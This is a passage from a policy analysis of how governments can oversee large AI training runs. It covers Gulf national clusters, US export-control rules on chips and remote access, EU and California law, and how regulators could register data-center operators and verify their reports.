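A government can order companies on its territory to report on a data center. This gets harder when the chips come from a second country and the customer from a third, and harder still when the government that should receive the report has invested in the project. National clusters often have both problems.

### Four meanings of "sovereign"

Governments and chip sellers often call this capacity "sovereign". The word can mean that the chips are in the country, that the state or a domestic company owns them, that a domestic company operates them, or that only the country's law applies to them.

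A regulator's power over a cluster depends on where it is, who owns and operates it, and whose laws apply. The regulator can send inspectors to a cluster on its own territory or have the electricity cut off. A domestic owner can decide who rents the chips, and a domestic operator has the usage logs. If only domestic law applies, no foreign government can demand those logs or order the cluster shut down.

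Hardly any country can achieve the last of these. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that US export controls can apply to an AI chip throughout its life, including its use, storage and disposal. They can also cover chips made entirely abroad with US technology. In May 2025 the US government advised that even using certain advanced Chinese chips could break its rules, because their makers had probably needed US licenses to design and produce them.

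Epoch AI estimates that around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for national clusters outside the United States. Companies rather than states seem to own most of these clusters. Some of those companies are GPU clouds, so adding the 15% to the GPU clouds' share would count some chips twice. Epoch AI's ownership data also don't record which country the chips are in, so they can't show how much compute each government could inspect.

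An earlier study, *Compute North vs. Compute South* by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, listed every region in which six of the largest US and Chinese cloud companies offered computing in October 2023. Customers could rent Nvidia GPUs in 101 of the 187 regions, and the United States and China had 49 of those 101. The European Union had 11, India three and Britain two. Saudi Arabia had one, with a type of chip from 2017. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had three cloud regions, none with GPUs, which put it in what the study calls the "Compute Desert".

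The study shows how little of the Gulf's computing a regulator could have monitored through the big clouds just before the region began planning some of the world's largest AI sites. It doesn't prove that the UAE had no AI chips, because it counted regions rather than chips and left out Google's TPUs, private clusters, smaller clouds and government machines.

### Stargate UAE and Humain

In May 2025 the US and UAE presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named G42, an Emirati technology company, as leader of a consortium with US partners. The campus's first cluster is the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE. Its partners announced the same month that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

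Saudi Arabia set up Humain in the same month. The company belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and plans to build data centers, rent out computing power and develop its own AI models.

| | Stargate UAE | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 1 gigawatt, within a 5-gigawatt campus | More than 6 gigawatts |
| Position in autumn 2026 | First 200 megawatts expected by the end of the year | 84-megawatt expansion announced; total in operation unclear |
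| Owner | G42 is building the site | Public Investment Fund, through Humain |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain, for its own cloud |
| Main users | OpenAI, with some capacity likely for Emirati users | xAI, under a 2025 plan, and an unnamed US customer |
| US chip approval | Licenses in November 2025; listed companies exempt since July 2026 | Licenses in November 2025 |

The Abu Dhabi campus was still largely a plan in late 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase should start operating before the end of the year. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) said the first 200 megawatts were still expected in 2026. At about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts could power roughly 90,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations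 in about 13 days at 40% utilization.

War has changed the rest of the plan. In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted US forces and damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. A month later, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target. In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt project (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new design as a network of smaller sites across the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the changes or how they would affect the cost and schedule.

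Smaller sites would not put the UAE below the thresholds regulators use. If it divided 5 gigawatts into 25 sites of 200 megawatts, each could still complete a 10^26 run in two weeks. But regulators would have to check 25 sites instead of one, and satellite images would reveal much less about an underground hall, so the operator's own records would matter more.

Humain's published figures are also mostly for plans. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reported in September that the company was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors and had said construction remained on schedule despite the war. In October, Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 megawatts of this was for an unnamed US customer.

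Those 50 megawatts could power about 23,000 Blackwell GPUs, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over seven weeks. Humain must know who the customer is, and US licensing officials may have asked for the customer's identity. A regulator in any other country would have to get that information from Humain, the US officials or the customer.

### What Washington asked for in return

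The United States approved the first large chip sales to both countries in November 2025. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that the licenses let leading companies in each country buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or their equivalent. If that means 35,000 individual GPUs, they would draw about 77 megawatts, less than half of what the first phase of Stargate UAE could supply, but they could still complete a 10^26 run in about 33 days.

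The US government requires G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but that phrase doesn't specify whether they must report who trains which models, or only where the chips are and how they are guarded. Morgan Lewis suggests that the more detailed conditions for chip sales to China may indicate what the government will require elsewhere. Those conditions require the buyer to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. This is close to the KYC duty in the cloud proposals, although its purpose is to keep chips away from foreign militaries, not to measure training runs.

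Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a July 2026 US rule that replaced licenses with a list of approved buyers for much of the Emirati chip trade. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a license. So can G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight US companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors, which must apply for a place on the list. MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company, still needs licenses but can expect a favorable review. Humain does not benefit from the rule, which covers only the UAE.

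A license lets officials attach conditions to a particular shipment, such as a report on who will use the chips. The US export-control agency expects the new rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, so it will have fewer chances to set such conditions. The agency also has staff in the UAE who work with local authorities to stop smuggling. These staff can help establish that the chips stayed in the country, and location checks on the chips might too, but neither shows what a customer did with them.

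The exemption applies only if the final recipient "and all end users" are on the list. This condition may not cover cloud customers. In US export law, an end user is normally someone who receives the item, and a company that rents computing over the internet never receives a chip. An unlisted company could perhaps rent a large cluster from G42 without affecting the exemption.

Some restrictions on users remain. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that sellers still need a license if they know that someone will use the chips to train models for Chinese-headquartered companies for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader rule from November, which requires licenses for chips in data centers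 that provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. To comply with either rule, an operator must know something about its customers, but neither rule gives it a reason to add up the training compute of a customer from Europe, India or the United States.

### Europe, India and Britain

Most other national programs are smaller and intended mainly for domestic researchers and companies. The European Union's gigafactories are the exception in size.

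| Program | Size | Owner | Who vets users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories (planned) | About 100,000 advanced AI chips per site | Public-private partnerships | Probably public bodies for research and the operator for paying customers |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs in late 2025, across many sites | Private data center companies | The government program, for subsidised use |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 GPUs at one site | University of Bristol, with government funding | Public bodies that review research applications |

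Europe already has a large public system, LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland owned by a joint program of European governments. Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote that LUMI, with 11,912 AMD chips, might be a serious alternative to commercial clouds. They thought most national programs were too small to be serious alternatives, and noted that many used privately owned machines anyway.

Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government pays part of the price when approved startups, researchers and public bodies rent GPUs from private companies. In 2025 it allocated 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam, an Indian company that develops language models. At 40% utilization, that is enough for about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below 10^26. Because the government was paying part of the bill, it knew the developer, its purpose and the most compute it could use before the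 work began. Customers renting other GPUs from the same companies at full price would not need to apply to the program.

Britain's Isambard-AI is even easier to supervise. A public university runs it and researchers have to explain their projects to get time on it, so nobody is likely to train a frontier model there unnoticed. Assuming 40% utilization and no other users, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 54 days, and one of 10^26 would take almost 18 months.

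But an application process mostly tests whether a project is eligible and worth the money. Reviewers looking for good science may not think to check who ultimately owns a company or what a finished model could do. The gigafactories will need stricter checks, because one site could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under a month and the private partners will want to sell capacity.

### Whose regulator gets the report

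Suppose OpenAI trained a model with 10^26 operations at Stargate UAE. The UAE could demand records from G42 and Oracle because the machines are on its territory, and the United States could demand them from OpenAI and Oracle because both are American companies. A European regulator could question OpenAI if it sold the model in Europe, but would have no easy way to check the answers against Oracle's logs unless the UAE or the United States shared what they had.

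Now suppose Humain rented the same amount of computing to a Saudi developer. Neither the operator nor the developer would be American, so Washington would have to rely on the conditions attached to the chips. European regulators would be in roughly the same position as before.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a state can most easily enforce its power over machines on its own territory. A state can write laws that cover data centers abroad, but other states may contest them. The best-known example is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities obtain a warrant for data that a US company holds anywhere in the world. China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach.

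These laws can force an operator to choose which country's law to break. Oracle would face that choice if the UAE made it illegal to disclose a government customer's records and a US court ordered Oracle to hand them over. The Emirati authorities could act against its staff, buildings and chips in Abu Dhabi, but its headquarters and most of its business are in the United States. Oracle would probably try to get the two governments to settle the matter, and the regulator might wait months for its report.

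Morgan Lewis describes a smaller conflict of this kind. Customers in China may be unable to agree in a contract that US export controls apply to them. The firm suggests each side could instead promise to supply the information the other needs to obey its own country's laws, without endorsing either country's rules. It admits this makes the contract less certain.

Something similar could work for compute reports. Two governments could agree in advance that an operator will send both of them the customer's name, the number of chips and the hours. They would still need a way to handle customers whose names one government wants to keep secret.

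### Whether a state will report on itself

Abu Dhabi's government has several interests in the developers it hosts. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with the emirate's government, state investment institutions and energy companies. Regional funds have also reportedly discussed joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. Abu Dhabi could become OpenAI's electricity supplier, customer and shareholder. An Emirati regulator that paused an OpenAI training run would then hurt its own government's investment.

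The conflict resembles the one between CoreWeave and its large customers, except that a regulator outside the deal oversees CoreWeave, while in Abu Dhabi the regulator and the investor may answer to the same people. The United States also has an interest, since the campus is part of an agreement between the two governments, and Washington may not want to embarrass a partner over a report.

Military work is the most likely to go unreported. According to Stan, the revised Emirati plan includes facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive military computing. Few governments would tell a foreign AI regulator what their armed forces were training, and the July rule has removed the license application through which Washington would have learned of each chip purchase. A reporting scheme could openly exempt military clusters and record only their size. Someone would then at least notice the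 missing chips if a civilian developer used a military site.

Public ownership doesn't always lead to secrecy. A university that runs a national cluster has no shareholders to please and little to gain by hiding a user. Ownership matters less than whether the agency that receives the reports is independent of the people who want the project to succeed.

### How much leverage the United States has

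Nearly all government-backed clusters need US chips, and the largest also need US companies to run or rent them, so the US government can set terms. Some people nevertheless expect AI development to move to these clusters to avoid oversight, because a rich state can finance a gigawatt site, offer cheap power and choose not to ask what developers do there.

Recent events favor the second view. The UAE spent years seeking better access to US chips. ServerNews reports that G42 is thought to have agreed, before its deal with Microsoft, to end its cooperation with China in exchange for US technology. Even Microsoft and OpenAI had to wait months for licenses to equip data centers in the UAE. Huawei tried to sell its AI chips there, but the Emirati government kept pursuing American ones.

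This leverage is strongest before the chips arrive. After that, the United States can withhold spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips, and US operators can withdraw their staff. These threats would be serious for a cluster that needs replacing every few years, but they wouldn't stop a two-week training run, because the host would still have the machines.

Washington also has to be willing to use its power. It justified the July rule partly by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and called on the Commerce Secretary to testify about its risks to national security. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to President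 Trump's family. A government with so much at stake in a partnership may hesitate to suspend it, though none of this shows that officials would ignore a violation.

So far, the United States has used its leverage mainly to keep chips and computing away from China. The July rule does not require anyone to report large training runs, so an approved company could complete one in Abu Dhabi without reporting it and still comply. Other governments have less leverage, unless they control something the project needs or a market where the developer wants to sell.

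The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless the US government extends it. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list, which would give the government its next opportunity to ask for reports on their largest customers as a condition. The rule doesn't define what would make them US companies. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a report in July that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to US investors. If G42 also moved its legal headquarters to the United States, US authorities could demand records from it directly, as they can from Oracle, even after all its chips had been delivered.

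## What the law requires of operators

Since November 19, 2026, US export rules have required data center operators in other countries to find out whether their larger customers belong to Chinese companies. No US federal law requires an operator to report that a customer is training a very large model. The United States began creating such a requirement in 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. Since then it has regulated operators mainly to keep American chips away from its rivals.

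### The reporting duties that ended in January 2025

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. This applied to clusters whose machines shared one data center and a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second together.

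This duty applied whether or not the owner had customers, so it could cover self-built data centers. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, which could perform just under 10^20 operations a second at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits. The order referred to the theoretical maximum, which favors the 8-bit figure, so it probably covered Colossus, which a rule about cloud customers would have missed.

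A cluster too small for the order's reporting requirement could still train a model above its threshold for training runs. For example, 32,500 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, but their peak speed is about 6.4 × 10^19 operations a second even at 8-bit precision. The developer would have had to report the run, but the owner would not have had to report the cluster.

The Commerce Department started collecting reports from developers in early 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed making the reports quarterly. BIS had not adopted the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

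A separate Commerce proposal, from January 2024, came closest to the know-your-customer schemes that Egan and Heim had recommended. US companies that rented out computing would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of the people who ultimately owned the account. They would also have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses customers logged in from, and certify their procedures to the government each year. The same checks would have applied to foreign resellers of their services. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking.

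Commerce had not adopted this rule either by January 2025. The revocation removed the legal basis for the training reports, but the identity checks were also based on an order Trump signed in January 2021. Commerce could therefore revive the identity checks without new legislation, though providers would still not have to check American customers.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to regulate where AI chips went. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* tightened export controls on the chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The rule sorted countries into tiers that determined how easily their companies could buy the chips.

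Large data center operators could apply for a general approval instead of a license for each shipment. An approved operator had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another or building a data center in a country it had not already listed. An operator based in one of a group of favored countries could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that group. To enforce this cap, BIS would have needed to know how many chips each approved operator had and where they were, but it would not have learned who used them or for what.

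None of this took effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure which parts still applied, because some parts had restated older BIS guidance.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

Two measures in 2026 dealt with Chinese customers more directly. In January, BIS set conditions for selling some AI chips to China. Besides the customer screening described earlier, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips' speed matches the license application. The applicant must also list remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent company is located in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. This is one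 of the few US requirements for a list of cloud users, but it applies only to these sales and doesn't require the applicant to report how much computing those users do.

On May 31, BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that companies headquartered in a "D:5" country need a license to buy advanced AI chips wherever in the world they operate. "D:5" is the US government's label for countries under an arms embargo, which include China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a license, just as its parent does in Shanghai.

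The subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a data center next door. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The exception for military intelligence and weapons work, described earlier, applied only if the provider knew about that work, which it rarely could without seeing the customer's code.

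### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. It refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", the administration's official term for AI since September. BIS wrote it with others, and its press release (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

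The BIS rule restricts computing rentals indirectly, by regulating chips, without declaring the rental itself an export. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers containing them, or moves them from one foreign country to another, needs a license if they know the hardware will go to a data center that gives a company from an embargoed country or Macau a significant amount of computing.

A "transfer (in-country)" also requires a license. In US export law, this term includes a change in how someone uses an item within one foreign country. Suppose a data center in Norway has spent two years renting H100s to European companies and then signs a large Chinese customer. The chips stay where they are, but the change of use counts as a transfer, and the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license first. This applies even if the current owner bought the chips second-hand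 and never dealt with the original exporter. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the license requirement, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of US content doesn't apply.

The rule covers data centers "wherever located", which seems to mean anywhere outside the United States. Chips that stay in Virginia have not been exported, and an in-country transfer can occur only within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore appears to be outside the rule, although the January 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify it. BIS said it was concerned about data centers in third countries.

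### What counts as significant computing

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or about 300 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. It would draw a little over one megawatt and cost about $1.1 million a month to rent at $2 an hour per chip. At 40% utilization, it would take just over a year to complete a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The cloud proposals would have checked customers with tens of thousands of chips, but operators outside the United States now have to be alert to customers with fewer than a thousand if there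 is any chance they are Chinese.

TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental doesn't affect it. A customer could use 700 H100s for years and stay under the limit, while a customer renting 1,000 for a month would exceed it.

Computing counts toward the limit if it comes from one data center or several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Large clouds commonly work this way, so a hyperscaler might have to add up a customer's chips across many sites. A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies would apparently stay under the limit at all of them, much as bank customers once split deposits to avoid triggering a report. The customer would have 7,000 chips in total, but slow connections between the sites would make a single large training run difficult.

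Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting to BIS on both the size of the limit and how the total is calculated. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines they rent to customers from embargoed countries apart from their other machines. This would help monitoring because a regulator could then meter those machines separately.

### Checking who owns the customer

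An operator breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the customer's ownership and use, but US export law defines the word broadly. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The government can also infer knowledge when a company has deliberately avoided the facts, so never asking customers who owns them doesn't protect an operator.

BIS also requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in embargoed countries or Macau. The license requirement is narrower. If a Dutch startup has a Chinese investor with a 10% stake, the operator should find out about the investor, but it needs a license only if the startup or its ultimate parent is headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau.

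Ultimate ownership is often hard to establish, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose Chinese links US officials have investigated. Heim and colleagues would have reserved expensive inquiries for the very largest customers, but under the November rule an operator may have to make them for any customer who wants 760 H100s.

The rule also covers indirect access, so resale makes the search longer. If Microsoft leased chips from a GPU cloud in Finland and rented them to a Chinese company, the GPU cloud would see only Microsoft's name. The rule gives the GPU cloud a strong reason to make Microsoft promise in the contract that no such customer will use the machines, or to ask who the users are. Egan and Heim's proposal would have created the same pressure for every large customer, whatever its nationality.

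One exception depends on what the customer does. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online, don't need a license because BIS considers them less of a threat. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent thousands of chips in Europe to rank videos, but the operator would need a license before the company trained a language model on them. The operator has to tell these uses apart, but on a bare-metal rental it sees mainly power use and network traffic. The published experiments on classifying workloads weren't designed to separate recommender training from other kinds. Many operators will probably rely on a written promise from the customer.

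BIS will review license applications case by case rather than refuse them automatically. This could be the most informative part of the rule, because an operator that applies will have to explain who the customer is and what the customer wants, whereas turning a customer away at sign-up leaves no such record.

### Five more countries

The rule also adds a license requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for US companies. BIS considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be diverted elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Shipments to many countries, including most of the Gulf states, already needed licenses, although the UAE received an exemption in July.

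The exemption covers companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided the seller reports the shipment to the government. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia without a license, and CoreWeave could open a site there on the same terms. Amsterdam-based Nebius and London-based Nscale would each need a license, as would any local company or government-backed project.

This favors American clouds over their foreign competitors. It also helps with monitoring, because BIS will receive either a report or a license application for every legal shipment to these countries. If BIS kept the reports and applications together, it would have the start of a list of clusters there, including ones too small to attract attention. The list would show who received the chips, but not who rented them later.

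BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, impose new license requirements, lower their status in the export-control system or blacklist the companies involved. This gives a country like Malaysia, which has attracted a lot of data center investment, a good reason to inspect local operators itself.

The rule also requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips. BIS has left factories fewer ways to show otherwise when the chip's designer is in a country subject to license requirements. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to avoid buying or renting American AI chips by having its own made abroad.

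### Transition dates

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect, and BIS formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 19, 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers that already served covered customers need a license to continue |

The February date could be difficult to meet. An operator must obtain a license within the 90 days, not just apply for one, and even Microsoft and OpenAI waited months for theirs in the UAE. An operator that carries on without one may "face future export restrictions". For a company whose business depends on each new generation of Nvidia chips, that may be worse than a fine. It may drop the customer, who could then move to a provider in a country that cares less about American rules.

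Some past rentals may also be in doubt. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes several contestable assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice would have a reasonable defense.

### Ownership and dangerous models

BIS justifies the rule by the harm that advanced models could do, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction or coordinate cyberattacks. But an operator's duties under the rule depend on who owns the customer and how many chips the customer gets, not on how dangerous the model is or, apart from the recommender exception, what the customer trains.

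A Norwegian data center might have two customers. A French company rents 32,500 H100s for 90 days and completes a training run of 10^26 operations. A Chinese retailer's subsidiary rents 800 H100s for the same period to detect fraudulent payments, using about one-fortieth as much computing. Under the November rule, the data center needs a license to serve the retailer's subsidiary but doesn't have to tell BIS or any other US agency about the French company.

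The design suits the government's aim of denying computing to companies in certain countries, because operators can check headquarters and chip counts before the work starts. The old exception for military intelligence depended on the customer's intentions and was far harder to apply. A rule about dangerous models would also be hard to apply, because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until someone has trained and tested it.

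The rule may still help a future regulator, because operators will have to build systems that trace ownership, count each customer's chips across linked sites and pass questions down a chain of resellers. These are the most laborious parts of the KYC scheme that Egan and Heim proposed. A government could then require reports of large training runs at modest cost, at least outside the United States. Operators inside the United States, where most of the leading developers' chips probably are, have no new systems to build on.

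### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would address the domestic gap. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, and the location of the chips would matter much less. The November rule did not need the bill because BIS based the rule on the movement and use of chips, which it already controls.

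The bill would give BIS a power but not require BIS to use it. It also would not cover American customers, so it could not by itself produce reports on OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

The Cloud Security Act, also before Congress, provides for voluntary reporting by cloud companies. A provider that shares information by choice is less likely to count as the government's agent under the Fourth Amendment, which was Lu's main concern about compulsory inspection. But the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that sell computing to the public from volunteering customer records to the government, so even a voluntary scheme may need Congress to permit it.

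Commercial incentives would weaken voluntary reporting. Providers would have far more to lose by reporting a customer that brings in a third of their revenue than by reporting a stranger with a stolen credit card, particularly if a competitor promised to report nothing. Voluntary reports would therefore be least common for the largest contracts, which are the most likely to involve frontier training.

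### The European Union

The EU AI Act places many duties on "providers", meaning companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. A company that only rents out chips is not a provider in this sense, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require it to identify its customers or report their training runs.

EU law places fairly strong duties on the developer. A company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore fall due before training ends, which makes it the closest thing in current law to a report on a training run. The developer must also document the computing power, time and energy used in training. It must test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been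 able to fine developers that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

All of these figures come from the developer. The Commission can demand more documents from the developer and evaluate the model, but the Act does not require cloud companies to file routine reports that could be used to check the figures. The Act also covers only models that reach the European market, so a developer that trained a model in Sweden only for customers in Asia could fall outside it.

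Other EU laws do apply to operators. The NIS2 Directive requires cloud and data center companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents, which fits the securer role Heim and colleagues described. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use and other figures each year. About 330 H100s with their supporting equipment would use that much, so the requirement covers sites well below the US limit of 760. An AI regulator could use the energy data to find sites it didn't know about and to question an operator whose account didn't match its electricity use. National defense sites are exempt, and the data doesn't identify customers.

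### State laws

California nearly required operators to identify their customers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered anyone running a cluster above 10^20 operations a second, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. When a customer rented enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to verify the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. These duties would have applied to hyperscalers and GPU clouds alike, whether the customer was foreign or American. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly to its use of a model's size and cost as a measure of danger.

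SB 53, which California adopted a year later, does not cover operators. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. This settles, at least in California, one of the questions that made it hard for providers to decide what to count. The largest developers must publish a safety plan and report critical incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, which matters most where a developer runs its own chips.

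New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, concentrating on large developers. A GPU cloud that trains no frontier models of its own has no reporting duty under either state's law, however large its customers' training runs are.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

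None of the six companies in the accord is a GPU cloud. Google and SpaceX both rent chips to competing developers, but they are included as developers, and Nvidia is included as the main supplier of chips. The six include the companies behind all five of the leading US developers whose computing Epoch AI tracks, so the accord covers the most important users well. It does not include CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, which supply much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing.

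Outside auditors could make up for some of that. An auditor with access to Anthropic's contracts could ask each supplier to confirm how many chips and hours it supplied, as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance. Standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could include this check. The accord is voluntary, so a supplier could decline to answer.

### Duties by type of operator

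The table shows what US and EU law requires of operators as of December 2026. It leaves out US sanctions, which bar American companies from serving listed people and organisations and so require some name checks everywhere. "Ownership checks" means the November rule's checks for data centers outside the United States.

| Type of operator | Identify customers | Report large training runs | Keep records |
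|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Ownership checks abroad; no general duty in the United States | Not for customers; for its own models, notice to the European Commission above 10^25 operations | Export records for five years; no duty to keep logs of customers' computing |
| GPU cloud | The same; foreign companies also need licenses for chips in the five added countries | No | The same as a hyperscaler |
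| Self-built data center | None while the developer is the only user; the same as a cloud once it rents chips out | The developer must notify the Commission above 10^25 operations if it will sell the model in the EU | EU documentation of training compute, written by the developer |
| National cluster | Ownership checks if it uses US chips outside the United States; licenses may add conditions, as in the Gulf | Not under the general rules; a license or the host country's law could require it | Export records, and whatever a license or the host country requires |

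## How a regulator can find operators and check what they report

A regulator can't check an operator's report until it knows the operator exists. Current law provides only parts of a list of operators. The EU's energy reports cover data centers of every kind, and the US export-control agency will learn of legal chip shipments to five countries. To find the remaining operators, a regulator would need overhead images and the records that chip sellers, utilities and planning offices already keep.

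### From the chip sale to the building

A register would have to list chips and sites separately, because chips move and buildings don't.

The chip list would start with Nvidia, which knows what it shipped, to whom and when. If chips start work about three months after their sale, as Epoch AI assumes, a regulator that received monthly sales records would learn of most new clusters before anyone could train a model on them. But Nvidia often sells to server assemblers, and the assembler may be the only one that knows the delivery address. If both companies reported serial numbers, the regulator could match Nvidia's sales to the assembler's deliveries. If Nvidia sold an assembler 10,000 GPUs and the assembler could document deliveries of only 9,000, the regulator could ask the assembler where the other 1,000 had gone.

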